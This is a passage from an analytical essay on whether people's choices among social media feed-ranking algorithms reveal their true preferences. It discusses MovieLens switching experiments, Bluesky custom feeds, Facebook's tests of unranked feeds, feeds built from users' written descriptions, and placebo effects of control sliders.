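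In this invented example, an observer who saw only the first contract would conclude that 55 people wanted help with self-control, more than twice as many as had a considered reason to accept. Offering the second contract as well lets the observer see how much of that demand to discount, assuming that hardly anyone sincerely wants to exercise less.

Allcott and colleagues accept that noise and a wish to please can drive demand for commitment, but give three reasons to think this matters less for their phone limits. Their participants set and kept limits over 12 weeks, whereas the gym members made a single decision about an unfamiliar contract. The value people placed on the bonus for using their phones less implied even greater awareness of self-control problems than the limits did. And people who used the limits more also tended to score higher on other measures of wanting to cut down, a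 pattern Carrera and colleagues did not find.

The 12 weeks seem the most persuasive part of this evidence. A person who sets a limit to be polite will find her app closing every evening, and she can raise the limit from the next day. Some people may have kept their limits out of inertia, but that is less likely when the limit is a daily nuisance.

Someone who tries a new feed once is also making a single decision about something unfamiliar, so the choice has more in common with the gym contract. A platform could adapt Carrera and colleagues' test by offering the same users a calmer feed one month and a livelier one another month, describing both in equally flattering words. If largely the same people accept both offers, then accepting the calmer feed is weak evidence of a wish for calm. The test would be less conclusive than with gym contracts, since someone may have good reasons to want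 a calm feed in March and a lively one during an election.

### A choice that binds almost nobody

Commitment, a choice made now that limits what one can do later, comes in different strengths. Most algorithm choices are near the weak end.

| Choice made in advance | When it takes effect | How to get out of it |
|---|---|---|
| Prepaying for visits to a doctor | At each visit | Miss the visits and lose money |
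| Phone limit in Allcott and colleagues' experiment | The next day | Wait up to 20 minutes for more time, if the group's version allows it, or raise the limit for the next day |
| Quickflix queue | When the disc arrives | Watch another disc |
| Choosing a feed | Usually at once | Tap another feed |

A commitment this weak would not hold back Frankfurt's unwilling addict, and making it is little evidence of whether Dana wants to be held to her choice. Bushong reports an experiment by Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger in which 59% of participants chose to make their earlier work plans more binding when this was free, but almost nobody would pay for it. Those who committed had shown more present bias beforehand, so the free choice was somewhat informative, but many of them may have been nearly indifferent.

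People who make a strong commitment can lose money if they wrongly predict what they will do, while a user who picks the wrong feed loses only a few minutes. Bushong also describes a study in India that offered people at risk of high blood pressure a contract to prepay for three visits to a doctor. In some versions, participants also paid a deposit that they would get back only if they attended. Between 62% and 77% of those who signed made no visits.

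A choice may become more informative over time if it is easy to reverse. If Dana can leave the calm feed in a second and is still using it after three months, she has passed up many chances to go back. That is better evidence than her first tap, provided she returns to the feed deliberately and not just because the app opens there by default. It is also a different kind of evidence, because it includes her behavior on the feed as well as her choice of it.

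Apple's Screen Time and Google's Digital Wellbeing mostly let people override a limit immediately. Requiring a wait would make the limit stricter without making it binding. Allcott and colleagues suggest that a short wait could work better if temptation fades quickly, because people are less tempted when they decide about a few minutes from now than about this minute. They randomised the waiting times in their experiment to study this, and consider it an open question how hard a limit should be to override.

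A feed could do the same by making Dana wait five minutes before it switches back to the popular videos. She might lose interest if she only wanted to escape a dull moment, but if she still wanted the videos after the wait, the platform would have better reason to think the calm feed didn't suit her. The wait would annoy her when she needed the news quickly, so she should probably be able to choose its length in advance too.

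## Field evidence on people who pick between ranking algorithms

In November 2014, MovieLens, a non-commercial film recommendation website, began letting its users switch between ranking algorithms whenever they liked, and it recorded what they did. Ekstrand, Kluver and colleagues (2015) analysed the feature's first five months in *Letting Users Choose Recommender Algorithms*. At the time, they knew of no other service that let people replace the whole algorithm.

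The study included 3,005 people who already had accounts, half of them for more than four and a half years. When each person first visited the new version of the site, they started on a randomly chosen algorithm and saw a short notice about the control for changing it. A change took effect immediately, and another click reversed it.

### Four recommenders with code names

Each algorithm predicted the user's rating for every film, then ranked films mainly by that rating, with a small bonus for popular ones.

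| Name on the site | How it predicts a rating | Description users saw |
|---|---|---|
| Peasant | Adjusts the film's average rating for how generously the user rates | "non-personalized" |
| Warrior | Uses the user's ratings of up to 20 similar films; films are similar if the same people tend to rate them alike | "based on ratings" |
| Wizard | Learns 50 hidden features of each film and how much the user likes each feature | "based on ratings" |
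| Bard | Uses points the user has shared out among groups of films | "based on movie group point allocation" |

The algorithms' names come from role-playing games. Ekstrand and colleagues wanted memorable names that would not reveal how the algorithms worked. Nobody started on the Bard, which was meant for new users, but anyone could switch to it. The Warrior was the algorithm the site had used before.

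The Wizard used matrix factorisation, which Ekstrand and colleagues chose to represent the state of the art in 2015. It starts from the Peasant's prediction, *b*, and adds a correction for the user's taste:

$$\text{predicted rating} = b + \sum_{k=1}^{50} (\text{user's liking for feature } k) \times (\text{amount of feature } k \text{ in the film})$$

The algorithm derives the features itself by finding the numbers that best reproduce the ratings people have already given. One feature might resemble bleakness, and the correction would then lower the predicted ratings of bleak films for someone who dislikes them.

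All four algorithms are designed to find films that people would rate highly, and none is designed to keep people on the site. So the experiment can show how people choose an algorithm, but not whether they would choose to switch away from a tempting one.

### What people did with the choice

Of the 3,005 users, 748 (24.9%) changed algorithm at least once. These users made a median of three changes, enough to try both personalised algorithms and go back to the better one. The total of 11,423 changes is a poor measure of users' interest because one user made 7,296 of them.

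Most people chose a setting quickly and then kept it. The median switcher made the first change within ten minutes and the last within 18 hours, and looked at only one page between changes.

By the end, 72.1% of the switchers were using a different algorithm from the one they had started on. That is close to the 75% expected if they had picked one of the four options at random, so the figure is not strong evidence that they had found something they preferred.

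More people settled on the Wizard than on any other algorithm. The Warrior was a close second, and the Peasant and the Bard were well behind. Among people who switched, Ekstrand and colleagues found no sign that the algorithm they started with affected the one they settled on.

This suggests that the switchers as a group had a stable preference, which the default did not distort. It doesn't show that each person would make the same choice again. If every switcher had chosen at random with the same odds, the final shares would also have been similar regardless of which algorithm they started on. MovieLens could have tested this by resetting everyone's algorithm after a few months and checking whether the same people made the same choices.

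The starting algorithm affected whether people switched. The published figures imply that about 300 of the switchers had started on the Peasant, 250 on the Warrior and 200 on the Wizard. If the three groups were about equal in size, roughly 30%, 25% and 20% switched, respectively.

The other three-quarters of users ended up with the algorithm the site had randomly assigned them. Some may have been content with it, but others probably never thought about it. A platform that treated their settings as choices would mostly be measuring its own random assignment.

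### Why the switchers chose as they did

Ekstrand and colleagues acknowledge that some people may have rejected the Peasant without judging its recommendations, because its label said it wasn't personalised. People who left the Peasant may have liked the idea of personalisation more than the personalised recommendations themselves.

The comparison between the Wizard and the Warrior largely avoids this problem, because the site described both as "based on ratings". Users asked on the site's forum what the difference was, so they can't have been choosing on principle. Slightly more users chose the Wizard. Some may have liked the name, or wanted a change after years of the Warrior.

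The researchers also tried to work out what people liked about the algorithm they chose. For most users, they reconstructed the lists of 24 films that the Peasant, Warrior and Wizard would have shown just before the experiment. The three lists contained about 54 different films on average, out of a possible 72, so users were choosing between substantially different lists. The Wizard predicted ratings most accurately and recommended the least popular films. The Warrior's lists were slightly more varied.

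None of these measurements predicted which algorithm a person would choose any better than knowing that the Wizard was the favourite. Nor did the account's age or the number and variety of films the person had rated.

This failure has two possible explanations. People may know things about their own tastes that the site's data don't capture, in which case the site can learn them only by offering a choice. Or the choices may be largely noise, as one might expect from people who looked at a page or so before deciding. Either would make individual choices unpredictable, so the experiment cannot distinguish between them.

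In one test, the researchers hid the last five films each person had rated and checked whether each algorithm would have recommended any of them. The Warrior succeeded for more people than the Wizard did. A site that judged its algorithms by how well they predicted behaviour in this way would therefore have picked the Warrior, even though more switchers preferred the Wizard.

Ekstrand and colleagues warn that this measure is hard to interpret, because an algorithm can score well by suggesting films people already know about. Engagement data have a similar weakness. A film that Dana would have watched anyway is easy to predict, but recommending it does little for her.

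### Short lists and longer use

The same research group had already asked MovieLens users to choose between algorithms in a survey, reported in *User Perception of Differences in Recommender Algorithms* (Ekstrand, Harper and colleagues, 2014). Participants compared lists from three common algorithms on qualities such as novelty, variety and accuracy, and then said which algorithm they would like to use in future.

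Participants were less satisfied with lists they found more novel and more satisfied with lists they found more varied, and their satisfaction predicted which algorithm they picked. With only ten films on each list, participants had no measurable preference between the algorithms later named the Warrior and the Wizard.

In the field experiment, more people settled on the Wizard, which recommended the most obscure films. Ekstrand and colleagues conclude that novelty puts people off mainly at first, and that they may come to like it with experience. If so, a platform that asks people to choose from a short preview will steer them towards feeds of familiar items.

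The evidence for this explanation is thin, though. The switchers made most of their choices within a day, so they had little more experience with the algorithms than the survey participants. The Wizard also differed from the other algorithms in ways besides novelty, and the researchers say they have no direct evidence that novelty made people prefer it. Among people who started on the Warrior, those with more novel lists were more likely to try something else, which is closer to the survey's result.

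The two experiments also measured novelty differently. In the survey, people said how novel a list seemed to them, whereas the field experiment used the popularity of the films. These measures can differ, because a well-known film from 1950 may be new to Dana, and she may have seen an obscure one twice.

The two studies give good reason to think that how a service presents the options can change which algorithm people choose. They don't settle whether the longer trial gave the better answer.

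### Choosing feeds on Bluesky

An important difference between films and social feeds is that a person picks one film for an evening but may scroll past hundreds of posts. The largest body of evidence on people who choose social feeds comes from Bluesky. *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* (2026) calls Bluesky's custom feeds the first widely used case of third-party middleware for recommending posts.

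Kleppmann, Frazee and colleagues (2024) explain in *Bluesky and the AT Protocol* that Bluesky's developers object to opaque, centrally controlled algorithms that put engagement first. The developers still wanted more than a return to chronological order because they think good algorithms are useful. A new user who follows few people needs help finding posts, and someone interested in a single topic may not want to read everything else that experts on it post.

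Quelle and Bovet (2024), in *Bluesky*, counted 39,639 feeds made by 18,352 people. They found that 139,033 early users had "liked" at least one feed, for a total of 295,902 likes, or about two each. Feed likes are public, unlike bookmarks, so some people may have liked feeds to be seen supporting them. A like also doesn't show that the person kept reading the feed.

Many popular feeds are defined by their subject or community. Quelle and Bovet mention one for science, run by professional scientists. In *Paper Skygest*, Greenwood and Garg (2026) mention others for trending news, machine learning and economics. Someone who picks the economics feed is mostly expressing a first-order preference for economics posts. Choosing "Quiet Posters", a feed that favours people who rarely post, comes closer to expressing a view about how ranking should work.

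Bluesky users can also pin several feeds next to the default and swipe between them. The Birchtree blog post *Revealed preference for donuts* describes the four its writer pinned: all posts from the people he follows, posts those people like, art, and general recommendations. On Mastodon, another social network, he enjoys chronological order on days when he checks in every hour. After a weekend away, he may find 1,000 posts waiting and would rather have an algorithm pick out the best.

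He is only one user, but his habits show that he prefers different algorithms in different situations, which a single setting would not capture. A platform would learn more about his preferences by recording which feed he opens and when than by asking him to choose a favourite.

### Who keeps reading Paper Skygest

Greenwood and Garg built one of these feeds. Paper Skygest collects posts about academic papers from the accounts a user already follows and shows the newest first. It includes posts that link to a journal or a site for research papers, or that contain at least three keywords typical of announcements of new work. The feed launched in March 2025 and spread by word of mouth. By August it averaged 1,147 users a day.

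About half the users of a Bluesky feed of research papers more or less stopped coming back after the first week. The rest used it almost as often 16 weeks after their first visit as they had in the second week. Because Bluesky users can leave a feed so easily, four months of continued use is much better evidence that someone wants the feed than her first tap.

The figures probably overstate somewhat how well the feed retains users. Greenwood and Garg left out anyone who had opened it five times or fewer, so people who tried it once or twice and gave up don't count among those who left. They also grouped users by total use. People who stopped early could hardly end up in the heaviest-use groups, so some of the persistence in those groups results from the grouping itself. Bluesky also sometimes loads a feed in the background before anyone looks at it, which inflates visit counts.

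To see whether choosing the feed changed what people did elsewhere on Bluesky, Greenwood and Garg compared the week before 796 already active users first opened the feed with the week after. The average user liked 0.56 more posts about papers, and the share of a user's likes that went to such posts rose by 3.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 5.0).

The rise in the share shows that people hadn't just become more active in general. They may still have become more interested in research that week, perhaps because of a conference or a new project, and opened the feed for the same reason. Either way, their clicks shifted toward the feed they had chosen.

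Some users posted about why they liked Paper Skygest. One said that politics had taken over her main feed for weeks and that Paper Skygest had made Bluesky useful again for following research. She may well have been reading the political posts anyway. Her comment is better evidence of a considered preference than her choice of feed, because it includes a reason. But Greenwood and Garg could quote only people who cared enough to post about the feed, and those who left after a week presumably posted less about it.

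People's clicks are biased by a post's position even in a feed they have chosen. Users of Paper Skygest were four times as likely to like a post at the top of the feed as one that never appeared higher than fifth. The feed puts the newest posts first, so the top post wasn't there because it was better. Greenwood and Garg point out that part of the gap may come from people who opened the feed to react to a friend's new post. But if the feed's builders ranked posts by likes, they would risk rewarding posts for having been at the top.

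Paper Skygest, a Bluesky feed, was designed to allow randomised experiments. From November 2025, for example, a random group of users got a version that included reposts. Such an experiment compares versions among people who chose the feed but not the version they got. The MovieLens design would work well on Bluesky. Researchers would start each person on a random version, let everyone switch, and see which version each person settles on.

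Any result would still apply mainly to people like Bluesky's users. They joined a network that encourages them to try different feeds, and readers of Paper Skygest are mostly people who care about academic research. People who have never opened their Facebook settings might behave quite differently.

### When Facebook turned ranking off

Large platforms have read their own evidence as a case against giving users this choice. In 2014, Facebook ran tests in which people could turn off the ranking of their News Feed. The journalist Will Oremus described an internal report on the tests, "Feed ranking is good", in a passage that Birchtree quotes. With ranking off, people spent less time in their feeds, posted less and interacted less, and eventually logged in less often. The report's author concluded that without ranking, "Facebook would probably be shrinking".

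Four years later, the company ran a different test, which Kantrowitz (2021) described from leaked documents in *Facebook Removed The News Feed Algorithm In An Experiment*. According to his account, quoted in Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021), a Facebook researcher all but switched off ranking for 0.05% of users in February 2018. These users had not asked for the change.

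| | 2014 tests | February 2018 test |
|---|---|---|
| How people got an unranked feed | They could turn ranking off | Facebook turned ranking off for them |
| Time in the feed | Fell | Rose |
| Interaction with posts | Fell | Fell |
| Other results | People posted less and eventually logged in less often | People hid 50% more posts and saw more adverts |

Time in the feed fell in 2014 and rose in 2018, but Facebook's staff saw both results as evidence for ranking. In 2014, they took the fall to mean that people had lost interest. In 2018, the researcher thought people were scrolling for longer because they had trouble finding anything worth reading. Both interpretations are plausible, so time in the feed alone can't show whether a feed is good.

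The 50% rise in hidden posts is better evidence that people disliked the unranked feed, because hiding a post is a deliberate rejection. Some of the rise may have come from people scrolling further and so seeing more posts to hide. The test feed was also worse than a plain list of friends' posts. It showed people twice as many posts from public pages they didn't follow, often because a friend had commented there. Facebook's ranking normally holds such posts back because users often complain about them. A chronological feed limited to the accounts a person follows would have left them out.

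### Friend lists that suit a ranked feed

An internal Facebook presentation from May 2018 is another reason to be careful with these tests. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, reports that an employee asked in the presentation "Is Ranking Good?" and answered "Probably". The employee called the evidence in favour nearly universal, since use of the feed dropped immediately wherever the company disabled ranking.

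Cameron and colleagues summarize this as people liking ranked feeds more than chronological ones, but the evidence they quote from the presentation measures how much people used the feed, not how satisfied they were with it. The employee also warned in the note that ranking by engagement "runs the risk of favoring the problematic", because problematic posts are often more engaging, according to Gizmodo's *Facebook employees wonder if their algorithmic feed is good for users*. Other employees disagreed in the comments.

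In the presentation, the employee argued that a ranked feed leads people to accept friend requests from people they don't much want to hear from, because the algorithm will rarely show those people's posts. The employee thought this changed what it meant to add a friend and discouraged people from sharing personal news.

If this is right, tests that switch off ranking for a few weeks are biased against the chronological feed. Suppose Dana has accepted 600 friends over the years, and the ranked feed mostly shows her posts by 50 of them. When Facebook turns ranking off, she sees posts by all 600 and finds the feed tedious. If she had always used a chronological feed, she might have only 80 friends and enjoy reading all of them. She would need time to prune her list before she could fairly compare the two feeds.

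The argument applies less to Bluesky's custom feeds, because people can add one without giving up the feed they already have.

### Being assigned a feed and choosing one

The 2018 test shows what happened when Facebook imposed an unranked feed on people. It says little about what would happen if people could choose one. Suppose a chronological feed would be worth 4 points more than the ranked feed to a quarter of users and 2 points less to everyone else. The numbers are invented. If the company moves everybody to the chronological feed, the average user loses half a point:

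$$\tfrac{1}{4} \times 4 - \tfrac{3}{4} \times 2 = -\tfrac{1}{2}$$

If the platform offers the ranked feed as an option and only the people who benefit choose it, the average user gains a full point. If half of those people never find the setting, the average gain is still half a point. So a ranked feed can do better on average in a randomised experiment even when many people on the platform have good reason to turn ranking off.

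This assumes that people can tell which feed is better for them. A user who dislikes the idea of algorithms might switch to chronological order on principle and then miss her sister's wedding photos. Adam Mosseri, then Facebook's vice president of product management, also argued that more controls could make things needlessly complicated for all but the most tech-savvy, as the Daily Herald reports in *Facebook tries again to explain the News Feed*. Three-quarters of the MovieLens users never changed their algorithm, which gives some support to this worry, though the unused control did them no obvious harm.

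The 2014 tests are more relevant because people could turn ranking off. Oremus's summary leaves it unclear whether Facebook compared everyone who had that option with everyone who didn't, or only looked at those who turned ranking off. The second approach would provide much weaker evidence, because people who turn ranking off may already be losing interest in Facebook. The report's author also went further than the tests by predicting what would happen if nobody had a ranked feed, when the tests involved people who could turn ranking off.

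Both tests also compared Facebook's ranking only with its absence. Neither could have detected that someone dissatisfied with both options might prefer a third, such as MySky's mix of engaging and constructive posts.

### Less use and less value

Birchtree objects that Facebook's finding matters to the company and its investors but need not matter to anyone else. In its analogy, a parent whose child usually picks a doughnut over a strawberry does not conclude that the child should never eat fruit again. The participants in Allcott and colleagues' phone experiment would probably agree, since most of them set limits to use their apps less.

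In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, too, a shorter session can be worth more to the user. Facebook's users would have spent less time in their feeds if turning off ranking had removed the items that were hardest to resist, leaving users better off, or if it had just made the feed boring.

The fall in logins is harder to dismiss. In the model, a person's reflective self decides whether to open the app, so fewer visits suggest that she expects less from it. But the phone experiment suggested that habit also affects this decision, so Facebook's users may have logged in less because a duller feed weakened a habit they didn't value much.

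The 2014 results therefore fit two explanations. People who turned off ranking may have found the feed worse and used it less, or they may have seen what they came for and had less reason to stay. Facebook could have learned more by checking how many people turned ranking back on. Someone who does so after a month has tried both feeds, so her return is evidence for the ranked one, though she may also be giving in to temptation.

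A few people have gone further and got rid of the feed altogether. Louis Barclay made a browser add-on called Unfollow Everything, which unfollowed all of a user's friends, groups and pages, emptying the News Feed. Users could still look up friends one at a time. Pluralistic (2021) describes it as a tool that helped people use Facebook less and enjoy it more. By Facebook's measures in the 2014 tests, each of these users would have counted as a failure. They had sought out the tool, so their experience can't show how most Facebook users would feel.

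## Studies of people who describe or adjust their own feed

Unlike people who pick from a menu, people who type a description of their ideal feed aren't limited to rankings that somebody else designed. But they have to know what they want and put it into words, and the system has to carry out their instructions. Recent studies suggest that each of these steps goes wrong fairly often.

### What people leave out

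In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that an "articulation gap" holds back custom feeds. People want such feeds, but when they describe one, they don't foresee many of the choices involved, such as how much sarcasm to allow in a feed of light humour. Popowski and colleagues connect this to two older findings in psychology, that people often think they understand something well until they have to explain it step by step, and that they tend to plan for the ideal case and overlook what could go wrong.

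To test whether prompting helps, the researchers recruited 400 American users of Twitter/X. Each participant picked a kind of feed they would enjoy and described it without help. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to write a second description in one of two ways. Half got written instructions to consider the feed's purpose, its topics, how they wanted to feel while using it, and what to prioritise or avoid. The other half answered questions from a chatbot, which asked about much the same things but adapted each question to the feed being described and offered examples. After each answer, these participants rated how important it was for the feed to follow it.

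A language model then used each description to filter and rank posts from a pool of 10,000 to 20,000 real Bluesky posts. Participants saw their two feeds side by side in random order. They rated the top 20 posts in each and said which feed they preferred.

| How people wrote the second description | Preferred the second feed | No preference | Preferred the first feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview with a chatbot | 48% | 23% | 29% |
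| Written instructions | 33% | 37% | 28% |

The published shares in the second row add up to 98%. The preference for the second feed was statistically significant after the interview but not after the written instructions. People who had the interview also liked 56% of the posts in the resulting feed and disliked 22%, compared with 50% and 28% in the feed from their first description.

Some people left out obvious details. One sports fan asked for game updates, scores and trade rumours without naming a sport, and got a feed that was mostly about soccer. When the chatbot asked which leagues mattered, the fan named American football, basketball, baseball and mixed martial arts, and liked the new feed much more. Another person asked for news about "my community" but didn't say where it was.

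The interview also made some feeds worse. Several people who preferred their first feed found the second one repetitive, and a Star Wars fan said the first had more Star Wars. Popowski and colleagues explain that extra requirements can dilute the one that matters most, especially when few posts in the pool meet them all. People also answered questions they had no strong feelings about, and the system could give those answers too much weight.

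### Why asking again may not help

The articulation gap doesn't seem to be just noise. If Dana were only mentioning whatever came to mind that day, a few more descriptions would fill in the rest. But the participants with written instructions got a second try, with reminders of what to consider, and on average they liked the result no better. Many had changed so little that they could hardly tell their two feeds apart.

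Some omissions probably persist when the same person describes their preferences again, at least within one session. These omissions bias that person's feed, but they could look like noise to a platform that studies all its users together, because different people forget to name different things, such as a sport or a region.

The interview may itself create some of the preferences it records. Popowski and colleagues say that participants often repeated the chatbot's suggestions, and sometimes copied and pasted them. The sports fan clearly already knew which leagues mattered, but someone asked whether the jokes in a feed should be playful or biting may be making up an answer on the spot, as in the experiments on preference construction.

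Participants may also have guessed which feed came from the interview and favoured it because they had put more work into it. The group with written instructions provides a partial check, since they also worked on a second description. They favoured the resulting feed by only 5 percentage points, compared with 19 after the interview. But the interview took longer, and people who did it felt more successful at the task, which may have made them more inclined to like the result.

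The interview seems to have raised people's standards too. Participants who had it gave lower ratings to the posts from their own first description than the other group gave to theirs. In the researchers' statistical model, the odds of a higher rating for these posts were 1.36 times as great in the group without an interview. Within the interview group, posts from the second feed had 1.28 times the odds of a higher rating than posts from the first. Dividing one by the other gives

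$$\frac{1.28}{1.36} \approx 0.94$$

People who were interviewed rated their improved feeds about as highly as the other group rated their unimproved ones. The interview apparently gave people better feeds by their own standards but left them no more satisfied than people who had never thought so hard about their feeds.

### Living with a described feed

*BONSAI* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 15 Bluesky users, all but one of them academics, who built feeds from plain-language descriptions and used them for a median of 11 days. In Bonsai, a language model turns the user's description into a list of sources and a list of things to include or limit. The user can edit both lists and choose how much weight to give to relevance, recency and popularity. The model then scores every candidate post from 0 to 10 against the user's instructions and drops those that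 score 0.

Participants made 36 feeds. They mostly asked for topics, such as college basketball or quantum computing, but for 15 of the feeds they also asked to see less of something. One participant wanted to avoid "outrage-farming content", and another wanted to see colleagues' posts about research but not their posts about politics. Such requests come closer to second-order preferences, because they presumably concern posts that would otherwise catch the participants' attention.

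Six of the 15 participants found that their first feed fell short of their expectations, and either gave up on Bonsai or built a different feed that worked better. Five were content with their first feed after minor edits, and four put in considerable effort and thought it was worthwhile.

A feed can disappoint even when the user has described it well. One participant asked for people in the local area and for accounts followed by people the participant already followed, but Bonsai had no location data and couldn't suggest accounts that way. It also made mistakes with requests it could handle. When annotators compared posts from 14 feeds with the users' written instructions, they judged 70% relevant, 16% irrelevant and 7% the kind of post that Bonsai should have excluded. So even with a perfect description, close to a quarter of the posts a user saw might have been wrong. Seeing a user abandon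 her feed therefore doesn't show whether her description or Bonsai was at fault.

Some participants knew what they liked but couldn't describe it. One tried to get a feed that matched their sense of humour but found that humour hard to explain. Another recalled the American judge who said he couldn't define pornography but knew it when he saw it. Participants suggested giving the system examples of posts they liked or disliked instead of describing them. For preferences like these, people's reactions to posts are probably a better guide than a written description.

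Others could describe what they wanted but felt uncomfortable doing so. One participant wanted to see less about a political conflict that was affecting their mental health, but felt it was wrong to write this down when other people had to live through the conflict. Another said that they were always creating an echo chamber anyway, but that it felt bad to write the rules for one. These reactions suggest that written requests are biased towards what people think they ought to want, even when they are only instructing a piece of software. (The researchers could read the requests, which may have made this worse.)

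Written descriptions might still let people click more honestly. One participant enjoyed being able to like or reply to a post without worrying that this would fill the feed with similar ones.

### Curating a feed for somebody else

Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, asked 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 to build a news feed by hand. They first used a survey to measure how far each person's behaviour differed from what they said they wanted. Participants had one minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight new posts of the same kinds, according to how much they wanted similar posts in their ideal feed. They gave more coins to posts from high-quality sources, but did not clearly engage with those posts more.

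The researchers interviewed only people who had engaged with a kind of low-quality post but gave it one coin or none. They excluded four people who showed no such gap between engagement and coins, because they were studying how people understand the gap, not how common it is. By their published counts, 34 of the 38 otherwise eligible people showed the gap. But ten coins split evenly over eight posts is 1.25 coins each, so giving a post one coin is hardly a rejection. The results therefore can't show what share of young people click in ways that conflict with their values.

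In the interview, participants built a feed for one of three invented people: a liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a young conservative. They named the values that should guide the feed, then selected and ordered posts from a set of 15. Their feeds put more trustworthy sources near the top than a ranking of the same posts by total engagement did. The feeds also overlapped less with the engagement ranking than randomly built feeds did. Most participants found their own feeds more satisfying.

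The feeds that participants made were compared with a weak baseline, though, because the engagement ranking wasn't personalised and used the reactions of everyone who had seen the posts on Facebook. Participants also knew which of the two feeds they had made.

A more basic difficulty is that people who choose for someone else may express norms instead of wants. Kim and colleagues deliberately had participants choose for an invented person, to learn what people think should guide a feed and to reduce the pressure to look good. One participant removed a dark post, reasoning that the invented person didn't need to deal with it. That choice may have little to do with what the participant would like to read.

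This could matter for political variety. The feeds in this study were about as politically mixed as the engagement ranking, and several participants deliberately included both sides. When Milli and colleagues ranked tweets by what people wanted to see themselves, the result contained fewer tweets from the other side. The two studies used different people and posts, but people may think balanced news is more important for others than for themselves.

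Some evidence suggests that the feeds also reflected participants' own ideals. Participants had divided their coins to describe their ideal feed, and these divisions matched the feeds they built better than they matched the engagement ranking. But because both tasks asked about an ideal, both may measure what people think a good feed looks like.

Four of the 20 participants built feeds that resembled the engagement ranking. Two of them thought like a company and tried to keep the invented person on the site. The other two wanted a trustworthy, educational feed, but didn't know which news outlets were reliable and ended up choosing attention-grabbing posts. These two participants' stated values reflected what they wanted better than the posts they picked. A system that accepted "trustworthy news" as an instruction and checked the sources itself would have served them better than one that let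 them choose every post.

### When a slider changes how people feel

In *Putting Users in Control of Their Recommendations*, Harper, Xu and colleagues (2015) studied controls that let MovieLens users adjust properties of their recommended films, such as popularity and recency. Users said the adjusted list fitted their preferences better than the original and was more helpful for finding films to watch. Most wanted more popular films, but a minority wanted more obscure ones. Some left the recommendations much as they were, while others wanted a completely different list, so no single default would have suited everyone.

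These results seem to conflict with the other MovieLens experiment from 2015, by Ekstrand and colleagues, in which the switchers' favourite algorithm recommended the most obscure films, though it may have appealed to them for other reasons. A designer would have recommended more popular films based on the slider, but might have recommended more obscure ones based on the switching.

The higher ratings for the adjusted lists could also be a placebo effect. Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues, in *The illusion of control* (2018), gave people a slider that supposedly set how popular the posts in a Twitter feed would be but actually put the feed in random order. People with this slider were still more satisfied with their feed. Hsu, Koshy and colleagues write in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (2025) that participants in the original study easily found reasons why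 even posts that didn't fit the setting were consistent with it.

Hsu, Vaccaro and colleagues ran a larger experiment to find out why. People might see a better feed because they expect one. They might also have learned to associate clicking with something good happening, or they might just like having a control available. Or a random order might be better than a chronological one because it brings up more surprising posts, in which case the slider wasn't a true placebo.

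The researchers showed Twitter feeds to 762 American adults from a random sample of households. The feeds were in chronological or random order and had a working slider, a placebo slider or no slider. The placebo slider raised satisfaction only slightly, much less than in 2018. The increase appeared only among people who had used the slider, which the researchers had predicted would happen if expectations were responsible. A follow-up with 123 Twitter users found the same small effect.

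Research on choice in general gives another reason not to exaggerate the placebo effect. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* reports 17 experiments with 10,825 participants. Choosing between equivalent options, such as lottery tickets with the same odds, rarely made people feel more likely to get a good outcome. If choice strongly distorted people's judgement, these experiments should have shown some sign of it, although feeling likely to win a lottery isn't the same as enjoying a feed.

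Even a small placebo effect matters, because the benefits of better feeds can be small too. In Popowski and colleagues' experiment, the interview raised the share of liked posts by only 6 percentage points. If Dana turns down the "Engaging" slider and reports a better feed, we can't tell from her report alone whether the posts are better or she likes them more because she believes she improved them.

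A description can also affect what people do afterwards. Around 2014, the dating site OkCupid told some users that they were highly compatible with someone, regardless of their real score. According to Hsu and colleagues, these users were almost twice as likely to start and keep up a conversation as users told that they were a poor match. A feed with a flattering description could attract more clicks for the same reason.

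### Mistaken ideas about how feeds work

People choose between feeds based on what they think the feeds do. El Malki and colleagues cite research from almost a decade earlier by Motahhare Eslami and colleagues, which found that many Facebook users did not know the site selected posts for their News Feed. Someone who thinks she already sees every post from her friends has no reason to look for a different ranking.

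Few people today are likely to be so unaware, but their theories of how feeds work are still incomplete. According to Popowski and colleagues, users mostly think of feeds in terms of topics, engagement and the removal of toxic posts. This may partly explain the articulation gap. If Dana thinks a feed can select posts only by topic, she will write "cooking" and not mention that she wants calm, practical posts without boasting.

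In Kim and colleagues' survey, the participants who were most satisfied with their existing feeds also thought they controlled them. One wrote, "I and I alone curate my own feed and content". Less satisfied participants thought the platform pushed posts for its own reasons. Controlling their feeds well may have made the first group satisfied, or they may have liked their feeds for other reasons and credited themselves.

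One Bonsai user said that pressing "not interested" on Twitter made unwanted posts disappear, while another said that asking Twitter for less of something never worked. Both may have described their own experience accurately, but Twitter gave them no easy way to check whether their requests had any effect. Hsu and colleagues note that platforms rarely explain what such controls do or let people verify that they worked.

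Mistakes of this kind can make a sincere choice misleading. Suppose Dana wants more to think about, so she turns up MySky's "Engaging" slider, assuming it finds posts that will interest her. She gets more posts she is likely to comment on, including angry arguments. If many users make the same mistake, a platform that averages their settings will conclude that people want more engaging feeds. A more accurate label would help.

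### Telling a good match from a placebo

Blind comparison removes the most obvious source of error, because Dana can't favour a feed for being hers if she doesn't know which one is. Suppose researchers randomly assign people who asked for a calmer feed to four groups. The average ratings below, on a seven-point scale, are invented.

| | The ranking follows the request | The ranking stays the same |
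|---|---|---|
| People see a message that the service has applied their request | 5.6 | 5.4 |
| People see no message | 5.2 | 5.0 |

A service that only compared ratings before and after the change would see a rise from 5.0 to 5.6 and might credit all of it to the new ranking. The bottom row shows that the ranking accounts for only 0.2 of the 0.6. The researchers can work this out without the group that sees a false message, which helps because Hsu and colleagues think it is rarely ethical to deceive people about the controls on a social feed.

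Blinding is harder when people can recognise their own requests. If Dana asks for cooking posts and sees one feed full of recipes and another full of football, she will know which is hers. A better test would compare her feed with one built from a stranger's description of a cooking feed. If her own description captured something particular about her taste, she should prefer her feed more often than not.

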